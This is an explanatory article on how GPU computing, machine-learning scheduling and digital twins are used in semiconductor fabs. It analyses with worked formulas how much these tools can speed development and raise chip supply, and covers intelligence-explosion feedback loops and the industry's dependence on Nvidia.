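The "or" causes most of the difficulty, because the program has to decide for every pair of lots which goes first. Twenty lots at one machine have 2.4 quintillion possible orders, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. Even much simpler versions of the problem are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of lots grows.

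### Choosing the next lot

Suppose a machine becomes free while three lots are waiting. Lots A, B and C arrived in that order and need 90, 30 and 20 minutes. If the machine processes them in order of arrival, they finish after 90, 120 and 140 minutes, an average of 117. If it processes the shortest job first, C finishes after 20 minutes, B after 50 and A after 140, an average of 70, although the machine works for 140 minutes either way.

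Now suppose the machine is set up for A and C, and switching to or from B's process takes 40 minutes. Starting with the shortest job requires two changes, and the last lot finishes after 220 minutes. The order C, A, B requires only one change and finishes after 180 minutes. But if A has to start within 15 minutes to avoid corrosion, it must go first. The best order also depends on what the next machines need, which this example leaves out.

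Fabs usually make this choice with a list of rules. In SMT2020, lots close to a time limit go first, then hot lots, then lots that match the machine's current setup. A further rule breaks ties. Stöckermann and colleagues compared five such rules in SMT2020 and in Minifab, a much simpler model with five machines. Tardiness is the total time by which lots are late, and the highest value in each column is 100.

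| Rule: which lot goes first | Minifab, wafers finished | Minifab, tardiness | SMT2020, wafers finished | SMT2020, tardiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to arrive | 98.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 3.2 |
| Least time left relative to the work remaining | 99.5 | 68.2 | 98.3 | 2.4 |
| Least processing left in total | 100.0 | 61.5 | 81.8 | 87.8 |
| Shortest next step | 98.8 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 100.0 |
| Earliest due date | 99.2 | 73.5 | 91.3 | 25.3 |

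The best rule for Minifab is one of the worst for SMT2020, so a fab can't simply adopt a rule that worked well elsewhere.

### More candidates before the next decision

A program can plan several hours ahead for a group of machines, instead of applying rules one machine at a time. It might start with a reasonable schedule, swap two lots, recalculate all the start times and keep the change if it helps. Chipmakers typically do this only for the busiest machines, often those for lithography. The program must be fast because conditions in the fab keep changing. Stöckermann and colleagues note that even if a program could schedule a realistic fab within a few hours, the schedule would be out of date minutes later.

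GPUs help because the program can check many candidate schedules independently. If a new plan is due every five minutes and a CPU core needs 10 milliseconds per candidate, the core can check 30,000 candidates in that time. A GPU that takes ten times as long per candidate but checks 1,000 at once can check 3 million. This is still a tiny fraction of all possible schedules, so the result depends heavily on how well the program picks its candidates, and checking a hundred times as many may improve the schedule only slightly.

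TSMC uses H200 GPUs for this kind of calculation. Nvidia reports "notable improvements in fab productivity" and says TSMC can now handle complex constraints better, but it gives no figure. It also doesn't describe the algorithm, how often TSMC updates the schedule or what the GPUs replaced. According to Quartz, the GPUs handle TSMC's production scheduling only "in part".

### Learning which lot to choose

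A neural network can also learn which lot each machine should process next, by trial and error in a simulated fab. Training takes days, but the finished network picks a lot in a moment. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, describes one network trained to direct a whole fab. The network calculates a score for each waiting lot from more than 5,500 numbers that describe the lot and the state of the fab. During training, it divides the scores by a setting η, converts the results into probabilities with the same formula as a defect classifier, and picks a lot at random according to those probabilities. The higher η is, the more often the network tries lots with low scores.

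The difficulty is that the effect of one choice appears much later, mixed with the effects of thousands of others. The researchers therefore divide the simulation into six-hour segments and train the network to minimise:

L = [(1/N) Σ (Q − γV) − r]²

The sum runs over the N choices made in a segment. Q is the predicted long-term value of a choice, and V is the predicted value of the fab's state when the chosen step ends. The factor γ, slightly below 1, gives later results less weight. The measured reward r reflects changes in the number of completed steps and in how fully the machines are used. Training fits the average contribution of all the choices to the fab's overall performance, and the network learns which choices help by comparing many segments.

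On ten scenarios kept out of training, the best version raised throughput by 20.7 per cent over a first-come, first-served rule. Always choosing the lot with the shortest next step, which requires no learning, raised it by 13.9 per cent, so the network beat that simple rule by only about 6 per cent. In SMT2020, the shortest-step rule had finished 21 per cent fewer wafers than first come, first served. One possible reason for the difference is that this test lasted only 90 shifts, or about a month, and a rule that favours short steps can do well for that long while lots with long steps pile up. The reward ignores due dates, which Yeganeh and colleagues suggest adding in later work.

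Infineon's researchers set a harder test, in which the network had to beat rules that experts had already tuned for each group of machines in the real fab. They trained it with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the network's weights, runs each variant through several weeks of simulated production and builds the next variants around the best ones. A more conventional learning method improved results only on Minifab.

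| Simulated fab | Reduction in tardiness | Gain in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Minifab and SMT2020 | 10 per cent or more | Less than 10 per cent |
| Real fab's data | Up to 4 per cent | Up to 1 per cent |

The 1 per cent is probably the better guide to what a well-run fab could gain, although the network controlled only some of the machines and the gains grew when it controlled more. With other mixes of products, the network lost some of its advantage and sometimes did slightly worse than the experts' rules. At 40,000 wafers a month, a 1 per cent gain is still 400 more wafers a month without new machines.

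Both studies simulated the fab on CPUs. Yeganeh and colleagues used GPUs to train the network, while Infineon's team ran a separate copy of the simulated fab on each CPU core. GPUs are poorly suited to simulating a fab because the simulation, like the logic simulation of a chip, is a long chain of dependent events.

### Cycle time and the number of wafers in the fab

Stöckermann and colleagues put the cycle time of realistic fabs at "many weeks". A common rule of thumb is one to one and a half days per mask, which gives about three to four and a half months for a chip with 89 masks, such as Nvidia's H100. Wafers spend much of this time waiting. For Minifab, the researchers set planned cycle times at 2.1 to 2.5 times the processing time, so wafer lots would spend 52 to 60 per cent of their time in the fab without being processed.

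Little's law connects cycle time with the number of wafers in the fab:

wafers in process = output rate × cycle time

Little's law holds for averages over a long period in which the fab starts as many wafers as it finishes. At 40,000 wafers a month and a cycle time of 3.0 months, the fab contains 120,000 wafers. If better scheduling cuts the cycle time to 2.7 months, the fab contains 108,000, but its long-run output is still 40,000 a month. The fab delivers the other 12,000 wafers as a one-time increase during the change, then returns to its usual rate.

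A shorter cycle time is still useful. Customers get their chips nine days earlier, the fab has less money tied up in unfinished wafers, and engineers who change a recipe learn sooner whether the finished chips work.

### Why output depends on the busiest machines

Each group of machines limits how many wafers the fab can finish:

output ≤ number of machines × available hours per machine / machine hours per wafer

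The hours per wafer include every visit to the group. Suppose a fab has ten scanners, each available for 640 hours a month, and every wafer visits them 24 times for 24 seconds. That adds up to 0.16 hours per wafer, so the scanners can handle 10 × 640 / 0.16 = 40,000 wafers a month. If the etching machines can handle 46,000, faster etching would not raise output, because the extra wafers would queue at the scanners. Two more scanners would raise the scanners' limit to 48,000, but output would rise only to 46,000, because etching would become the bottleneck.

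Scheduling can increase output if it keeps the scanners from standing idle or changing setup too often. With 2 per cent more working time on the scanners, the factory could process 40,800 wafers a month, whereas the same gain at the etching machines would at most shorten the wait there.

Running machines close to their limit also makes queues much longer. In the simplest textbook model, where lots arrive at random and processing times vary, the average wait at a machine is:

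wait = p × u / (1 − u)

Here p is the average processing time and u is the share of time the machine is busy. If processing takes one hour, the wait is nine hours when the machine is busy 90 per cent of the time and 19 hours at 95 per cent. A fab therefore has to choose how much of any scheduling improvement to use for making more wafers and how much for shortening the cycle time.

### What a digital twin of a fab contains

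A scheduler works with the machines the fab already has, while a digital twin of the factory can also show what would happen if machines were moved or added. Unlike the models of a single process chamber described earlier, the twin usually leaves out the physics of etching and deposition and requires only the duration of each step.

One part of the twin is a three-dimensional model of the building, with its machines, pipes and transport routes. Omniverse, Nvidia's set of software libraries for building and simulating such models, uses OpenUSD, an open format that can combine drawings from different design programs. The other part simulates the flow of lots. Yeganeh and colleagues' simulator, for example, uses data on the machines and their chambers, the processes each machine can run, the setups they need and where every lot currently is. SEMICON Korea's *Industrial Autonomy in the Era of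 Physical AI*, the outline of a talk by Nvidia's Jonghwan Lee, adds live sensor data, recipes, measurements and defect records. Lee wants AI agents to learn from all of these together, but the outline describes a plan and contains no results.

To test a layout, planners first check that the machines fit and that technicians can reach them for repairs. They then simulate several weeks of production and look at output, cycle time and the queue at each group of machines. The distance between machines can matter a great deal. In the fab that Yeganeh and colleagues modelled, transport between buildings takes significant time, while transport within an area takes almost none. If a step has to begin within 60 minutes of the one before and the journey between buildings takes 25, only 35 minutes remain for waiting. Planners might then move a cleaning machine next to the machine used for the following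 step and run the simulation again. They need to repeat each run with different random breakdowns, because a layout may look better than it is if few machines happen to break down in a single run.

A twin is useful only if it behaves like the real fab. Engineers can check this by giving it the lots, machines and breakdowns of a past month and comparing the simulated output, queues and cycle times with the fab's records. After correcting the twin, they should test it on a different month, since a twin adjusted to fit one month may predict others badly. A twin becomes outdated when the fab adds a product or replaces a machine. Nvidia's announcements about fab twins include no comparison with fab records, so the twins' accuracy is unclear.

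### Fab twins at TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix

TSMC's use of GPUs for scheduling is already affecting production, but FabTwin was still at an early stage in June 2026, and TSMC was only exploring it. Nvidia says that testing layouts in FabTwin before committing money to them "vastly improves planning efficiency", which is a strong claim for software at that stage. In 2025, Nvidia reported that TSMC was using Omniverse to speed up the design and construction of fabs.

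Samsung's plans are larger. In October 2025, the company announced with Nvidia that it would build an AI factory with more than 50,000 GPUs. "AI factory" is Nvidia's term for a data centre that trains and runs AI models. Nvidia says the AI factory will combine data from Samsung's machines and production lines to predict failures and improve processes. Samsung already bases its digital twins on Omniverse, and a real-time twin of its fab is supposed to help with planning, logistics and detecting unusual events. The announcement includes a measured gain for lithography but none for running a fab. A year later, Nvidia's web page for SEMICON West still described the AI factory as being built.

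SK hynix aims to have an autonomous fab by 2030. Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, said at Nvidia's March conference that demand for AI chips is growing faster than the industry can build fabs, so SK hynix also has to get more out of the fabs it has (The Korea Times, 2026). In Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*, Doh adds that customised products and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory in AI processors, have made fabs too complex to run on human experience and fixed rules alone.

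The plan has three parts. "Operational AI" would make decisions about production, defects and maintenance timing, according to Cleanroom Technology's *SK Hynix to build AI‑driven autonomous fab by 2030*. "Physical AI", which controls robots and other machines, would carry out those decisions. A digital twin would let SK hynix test changes safely.

The twin is the most advanced of the three, judging by what SK hynix has made public. Its sister company SK Telecom announced on 1 June that it had applied an Omniverse twin to SK hynix's fabs. IEEE ComSoc's *SK Telecom applies digital twins to SK Hynix semiconductor fabs* reports that SK Telecom had completed a proof of concept the year before. Commercial use will follow in stages, as Buntz (2026) also reports in *SK Telecom puts SK hynix fabs into an NVIDIA Omniverse twin*. SK Group, the parent of both companies, is building an AI factory with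 more than 50,000 GPUs. Nvidia (2025) lists faster production ramp-up among the aims of SK hynix's twins but gives no results.

### Robots and maintenance

Large fabs already move many wafer lots automatically. The newer idea is to coordinate mobile robots with the rest of the factory. Nvidia (2026) says SK hynix's digital twins can plan the robots' movements with cuOpt, a program that runs on GPUs and searches for good routes and schedules. The two companies are also exploring how to connect the twins to SK hynix's older software and to AI agents. They have not said how many robots use the system or how much time it saves.

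The available figures come from electronics factories, where the work is easier to automate. Foxconn, which assembles servers and phones, is building an AI agent that combines signals from machines and sensors and suggests what operators should do. According to Nvidia, Foxconn estimates that machine failures will fall by 10 per cent and labour productivity will rise by 15 per cent. Wistron, another Taiwanese server maker, analyses layouts up to 70 per cent faster with Nvidia's software. The faster analysis shortens planning, but it isn't evidence that the layouts are better.

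Predicting a failure lets technicians replace a part when the machine would be idle anyway. How much a fab gains again depends on whether the machine is the bottleneck. If breakdowns stop the scanners in the earlier example for 5 per cent of the time, cutting breakdowns by 10 per cent would free 0.5 per cent of the scanners' time, and the fab could make about 200 more wafers a month. The same improvement at the etching machines would shorten some queues but leave output at 40,000 wafers a month.

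## How much time is saved, and whether more chips result

Development projects, like fabs, have bottlenecks. A tool can make one stage thousands of times faster but barely bring forward the finishing date if most of the project's time goes to something else.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer, made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. Amdahl's law is the same formula that limits the gain from moving only the optical part of lithography to GPUs, and it works equally well for the months of a project:

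S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the project's time spent on the work that is sped up, s is the speed-up of that work, and S is the speed-up of the whole project. Suppose a project lasts 24 months and simulation takes 20 per cent of it, or 4.8 months. If simulation becomes instant, the project still takes 19.2 months. The table gives the project's length in other cases.

| Simulation's share of the project | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
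|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.8 | 21.8 | 21.6 |
| 20% | 21.6 | 19.7 | 19.2 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| 80% | 14.4 | 6.7 | 4.8 |

If the share is 20 per cent, increasing the speed-up beyond tenfold can save only about two more weeks. Costa said at SEMICON West in October 2025 that Nvidia's libraries made TCAD 20 to 100 times faster, according to Semiconductor Engineering. In this example, going from 20 to 100 times faster saves less than a week. The 31-fold saving in the recipe example falls within that range. Nvidia's announcements give many values for the speed-up, s, but almost never one for the share, p, which matters more.

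The share p should include only the time when simulations hold up the project. If engineers run simulations for five months while their test wafers spend six months in the fab, faster simulation doesn't shorten the project.

Laura Matz, the chief science and technology officer of Merck KGaA, a German supplier of chip materials, described the same problem at the fair. Models exist for every stage from discovering a material to using it in production, but speeding up one stage without the next saves little time. Merck is therefore trying to connect the data from all the stages. Mukesh Khare of IBM Research expects AI agents to raise productivity in chip design by at least 50 per cent, the gain IBM reports for software development. A team that is 50 per cent more productive finishes its work in two thirds of the time. If that work takes up half of a project, the whole project takes five sixths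 of the time.

A large speed-up in simulation may bring much smaller gains in a factory's results. Nvidia (2026) reports that Wistron simulates conditions at its $800 million AI server plant in Fort Worth, Texas, 15,000 times faster than before. The plant uses 10 per cent less energy and detects defects 5 to 20 per cent better. These gains are useful but far smaller than the speed-up. They also don't measure project time, and they come from assembling servers, which is much simpler than making chips.

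### Fewer experiments on wafers

Amdahl's law assumes that the rest of the project stays the same. Cheap simulation could change that, because engineers who can try thousands of recipes on a computer may need fewer experiments on wafers. If q is the share of the project spent on such experiments and f is the fraction of that time that remains, then:

new duration / old duration = (1 − p − q) + p/s + fq

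Suppose again that simulation takes 20 per cent of a 24-month project and becomes instant, which shortens the project to 19.2 months. If experiments take another 50 per cent, and simulation replaces enough of them to halve that time, the project takes 13.2 months. Running fewer experiments saves six months, compared with 4.8 months from the faster simulations themselves.

The evidence for a lower f is limited. Matz said that, by initial estimates, Merck's algorithms could halve the number of wafers needed to optimise a material's results in the fab. That figure comes from a supplier and covers only one part of the work. Lam's competition between engineers and algorithms and Argonne's deposition study also suggest a lower f, but both used simulated experiments.

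Halving the number of wafers doesn't necessarily halve the time, because a lot of 12 takes almost as long to go through the whole process as a lot of 25. If a project takes four passes of three months each, and each pass depends on the results of the last, leaving out one pass saves three months, while using half as many wafers in every pass mostly saves money. Experiments on a single process step produce results much sooner, so avoiding one saves less time.

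Simulation replaced some physical experiments long ago. In its post about SK hynix, Nvidia credits TCAD with cutting development from years to months and saving billions of dollars in experiments, even though a simulation can take several weeks. Chipmakers got those savings with slow solvers, so only the additional savings from surrogates and GPUs count as a benefit of the AI-defined fab. The experiments that were easiest to replace may already have been replaced.

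Engineers may also use the time saved to improve the product. If a chipmaker has promised customers a new process every two years, its engineers could use faster simulation to examine more transistor designs in that time. The chips would improve but wouldn't arrive any earlier.

The best case for saving calendar time is the yield ramp, the period after production starts, when yield climbs from a low level. Lam's virtual version of a process could speed up the climb. Suppose a new process has five causes of failure, and engineers need a three-month pass through the fab to confirm each correction. Confirming the corrections one after another takes 15 months. If the virtual process helps engineers find five corrections that don't interfere with one another, they could test all five in one pass and fix any remaining problems in a second, for a total of six months. Joseph Ervin of Lam, who presented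 the method at SEMICON West, did not report a measured time saving.

A fab produces more chips if yield rises faster on a new process. If yield rises steadily from 40 to 70 per cent over 12 months, the average for the year is 55 per cent. If it reaches 70 per cent after six months and stays there, the average is 62.5 per cent, and the fab gets 14 per cent more working chips from the same number of wafers. After the first year, yield is the same in both cases, so the gain happens once for each new process.

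### What limited supply in late 2026

An AI processor needs logic dies, which do the computing, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, advanced packaging and a substrate, the small wired board at the base of the package. The scarcest of these determines how many processors Nvidia can sell:

output = min(logic, memory, packaging, substrates)

Each term is the number of processors that the supply of one input could support. If there is enough logic for 120,000 processors a month, memory for 100,000, packaging for 110,000 and substrates for 115,000, then output is 100,000 a month. Memory is the limit, so better yield in the logic fab would not increase output.

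The main bottleneck in AI chip production has changed repeatedly. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The leading AI chips use CoWoS, a TSMC packaging method that places logic and memory side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. TSMC relieved the shortage by building more capacity. Epoch AI estimates that CoWoS output rose from 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later.

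Memory then became the tightest constraint. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. All three big suppliers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, were effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and for EUV scanners. One reason for the shortage is that each new processor needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component spending by the four largest American designers of AI chips rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025.

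Advanced logic was easier to get than CoWoS packaging or high-bandwidth memory. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers. Epoch AI expects this to become harder as new AI chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

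Nvidia's purchases in the autumn of 2026 suggest that it expected shortages in several parts of its supply chain at once. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported in October on billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical engines, which turn electrical signals into light. The extra supply will arrive in 2027 and 2028.

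On 17 November Nvidia announced further agreements. Kinsus, a Taiwanese substrate maker, plans to expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Samsung Electro-Mechanics will also supply more substrates, while Amkor and SPIL are adding packaging capacity. Although Kinsus is expanding at an existing site, it expects production to begin only in the second half of 2027 and is aiming to have the additional capacity in the third quarter of 2028, at least 20 months after the agreement.

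Supply is still growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before sales of Rubin chips are included in the data.

Part of this growth comes from more chips and part from better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, for example, shipments of Google's AI processors, called TPUs, rose by about 65 per cent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip shipped in the third quarter was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful as in the second.

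### Which limits software can ease

Better software can get more good chips out of existing machines, but it can't do the work of machines that haven't arrived.

| Limit | What software can improve | What still has to be built or delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and memory wafers | Yield, working time of the busiest machines | Scanners, etching and deposition machines |
| Packaging | Yield when joining dies, scheduling | Bonding machines, clean rooms |
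| Substrates | Detection of defects, use of machines | Production lines |
| Chipmaking machines | Time to design a new model | Precision parts, assembly |
| New fabs | Layout, planning of the installation | Buildings, power and water supply, machines |

While memory is the tightest constraint, improving its yield can raise processor output. A stack of high-bandwidth memory contains many dies, and one bad connection can ruin the whole stack. If a stack has 12 dies and each joins successfully 99 per cent of the time, about 89 per cent of stacks work. At 99.5 per cent, about 94 per cent work, so the same number of dies yields about 6 per cent more working stacks. In the example with memory for 100,000 processors a month, output would rise to about 106,000 without a new fab. An improvement at SK hynix could therefore be worth more to Nvidia than the same improvement at TSMC, until something else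 becomes scarcer than memory.

Shorter cycle times help much less, since by Little's law they bring a one-time delivery of wafers and leave the long-run output unchanged.

Computing power doubles every nine months, so ordinary growth adds 10 per cent in five to six weeks. If software raised the output of the whole supply chain by 10 per cent, which would be an ambitious result, it would put growth ahead by only those five to six weeks, unless the software kept improving. The 1 per cent gain that Infineon's scheduling network achieved on data from a real fab corresponds to about four days of growth.

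The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, so the same 10 per cent gain on that spending would have been worth about $5 billion, far more than most software costs. Chipmakers therefore have good reason to buy these tools, even if the tools hardly affect how fast the world's supply of computing power grows.

For new fabs, software mostly helps before construction starts. Finding a mistake in a digital twin, such as TSMC's FabTwin, could avoid months of rebuilding. But TSMC would still have to pour the foundations, wait for its scanners and install them. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners, so chipmakers have to wait their turn for them however good their plans are.

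### The loop between chips and AI

In his 2025 SEMICON West keynote, *AI Supercomputing for Next Generation Semiconductor Design and Manufacturing*, Costa described Nvidia's tools as part of a virtuous cycle in which better chips make AI more powerful, and more powerful AI helps engineers create better chips sooner. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* gives a working example. Nvidia trains its design tools on its own GPUs, so each GPU generation speeds up the design of the next and can also run the tools better.

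How far such a loop could go is a question that researchers of AI's future have studied in more detail. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill separate three loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. AI can improve its own software, the technology of chips, or the production of chips. In simplified form, the three multiply:

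effective computing power = efficiency of software × power per chip × number of chips

A software explosion needs only software progress. Adding progress in chip technology gives what the paper calls an AI-technology explosion, and adding chip production as well gives a full-stack explosion. Davidson and colleagues think the second and third are possible even if software progress alone runs out.

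Whether a loop accelerates depends on how quickly the problems get harder. Let r be the number of times the result doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. In a simple model where AI does all the research, each doubling of the result also doubles the work AI can do per month, but the next doubling requires the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes 12 months and r is 1.5, the loop accelerates, and the next two take 9.5 and 7.6 months. If r is 0.7, the loop slows, and they take 16 and 22 months.

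80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports that, based on estimates from past research, the value for software could be below one but has a good chance of being above it. It also reports Davidson's March 2025 estimate that a software loop would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten. Both figures depend on how soon the loop runs into other constraints.

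The obvious constraint on hardware is physical delay. If each doubling in the example with r = 1.5 also had to wait nine months for masks, wafers and packaging, the three doublings would take 21, 18.5 and 16.6 months, and faster research could never bring one below nine. Davidson and colleagues accept that the hardware loops would start more slowly, but argue that this doesn't prevent later acceleration, because AI and robots could eventually do the manufacturing and construction too, and because technology is still very far from its physical limits. That is a reasonable argument about the long run, but it depends on robots that can build and equip a fab, and none of Nvidia's tools comes close to that.

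Money is another constraint. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI argues that producing computing power even faster would require dramatic economic changes. Doubling output costs more in a loop that requires factories than in one that copies software.

### How long one turn takes

Nvidia's tools for fabs feed the loops through chip technology and chip production. The table gives rough times for one turn.

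| What improves | Nvidia's tools | Time for one turn |
|---|---|---|
| AI software | None of the fab tools directly | Weeks to months |
| The next chip, on an existing process | Design agents, circuit simulation, mask preparation | About two years |
| A new manufacturing process | Simulation of atoms, transistors, etching and deposition | Several years |
| Output of an existing fab | Inspection, process control, scheduling | Months |
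| New production lines and fabs | Factory digital twins | About two years for an expansion, often longer for a new fab |

The figure for the time to the next chip comes from Nvidia's own products. Its Vera processor began shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and the successor, Rosa, is due in 2028. Better design agents could shorten this gap. If design and checking take 15 of 24 months and become ten times faster, the whole cycle would take 10.5 months. Making them a hundred times faster would save only about six more weeks, because manufacturing and testing would still take nine months. Some of that time is hard to avoid even in routine production. Epoch AI assumes that fabs make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a processor ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before it ships.

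Software work can change much faster than any fab can. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, though this figure measures spending rather than progress.

In the quickest hardware loop, existing fabs make more GPUs, which should lead to better fab tools. This loop is weak for a different reason, which is that fabs need few GPUs. By Nvidia's 2024 figures, about 2,800 H100s could replace 40,000 CPU systems for lithography. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 790,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, so the lithography work would take less than half a per cent of that quarter's sales. A fab that made 5 per cent more GPUs would do very little to improve its next defect classifier. More capable AI models might improve it, but they depend mainly on what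 AI companies do with the chips.

The growth figures don't show an accelerating hardware loop yet. New computing power grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. This is weak evidence against the loop, because the sixfold growth followed a sudden rush of demand, and chipmakers adopted many of the tools too recently for them to have affected sales. So far, the evidence for a loop through chip technology is that chips are getting better. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic that the chips can do grew 2.6-fold. Nobody has separated the contribution of AI design tools to such gains from that of engineers, new memory and larger packages.

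### Dependence on Nvidia

Davidson and colleagues expect a full-stack explosion to spread power across many companies and countries, because so many of them contribute to making chips. But many of those companies now rely on Nvidia for computing. Together, the companies that use Nvidia's tools make most of the world's advanced chips, much of the chipmaking equipment and nearly all of the leading chip design software.

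SK hynix sells memory to Nvidia, buys Nvidia's GPUs, uses its software to simulate etching and plan factories, and is developing the next generation of memory with it. If SK hynix objected to Nvidia's terms in one of these areas, it would have to consider the effect on the others.

The concern is partly that the longer it takes a chipmaker to switch to another company's hardware, the more Nvidia can charge. Nvidia's CUDA-X libraries run only on its own GPUs. To switch, a chipmaker that has built cuLitho into its mask software must rewrite the code and check on real wafers that the new masks print as well as the old ones.

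Competition is another worry. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. TSMC also makes chips for AMD and Google, so a fab that runs on Nvidia's software produces processors for Nvidia's rivals. Nvidia could learn a good deal from joint projects about processes that its rivals also use, although nothing in the announcements suggests that it has misused this knowledge. Its supply agreements add to its advantage more directly, since the capacity that Kinsus dedicates to Nvidia isn't available to anyone else.

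If an update to a widely used software library introduced a small numerical error, several chipmakers could make the same mistake in their masks or simulations at the same time. Tests on wafers should catch most such errors, but a fab that had cut back its experiments would have fewer chances to notice them.

A shortage of GPUs is less of a danger. Fabs need far fewer GPUs than AI companies do, so Nvidia could easily give them priority and would have good reason to. Even the more than 50,000 GPUs in Samsung's AI factory equal only about 6 per cent of the H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in one quarter of 2024.

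Chipmakers also have alternatives, and the clearest evidence is TSMC's modest gain from GPUs in lithography. If Nvidia's figure for that gain refers to cost-effectiveness, returning to CPUs would cost TSMC roughly 20 to 50 per cent more for the same work. The switch would take time to arrange, but it wouldn't stop production. The loss could be greater for simulations that run 50 times faster on GPUs.

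Surrogate models are easier than solvers to move to other companies' chips. Engineers usually build them with general AI software such as PyTorch, which also runs on those chips, and they can keep the training data. The supply of those chips is growing quickly, as Google's TPU shipments show. Code written for cuLitho or cuDSS is harder to move. Cadence, Siemens and Synopsys could reduce the risk for their customers by supporting several kinds of hardware, just as Synopsys already supports AI models from different suppliers. At SEMICON West in 2025, Khare called for an open ecosystem in which companies develop most of their AI agents for chip design together and then adapt them to their own needs. This would make it easier for a chipmaker to change suppliers, but competitors would have to agree to share work.

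The largest chipmakers also have bargaining power. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity, so Nvidia could not move most of its production elsewhere within a few years. TSMC, however, could still calculate its masks on CPUs. Samsung and SK hynix have similar power while memory is scarce.

Smaller companies have less protection. A start-up like Alsemy, which built its product on PhysicsNeMo, has nothing that Nvidia urgently needs. Even TSMC's position depends on keeping an alternative ready. If software suppliers stopped maintaining the CPU versions of their programs, or chipmakers stopped testing those versions on new processes, switching back could take years.
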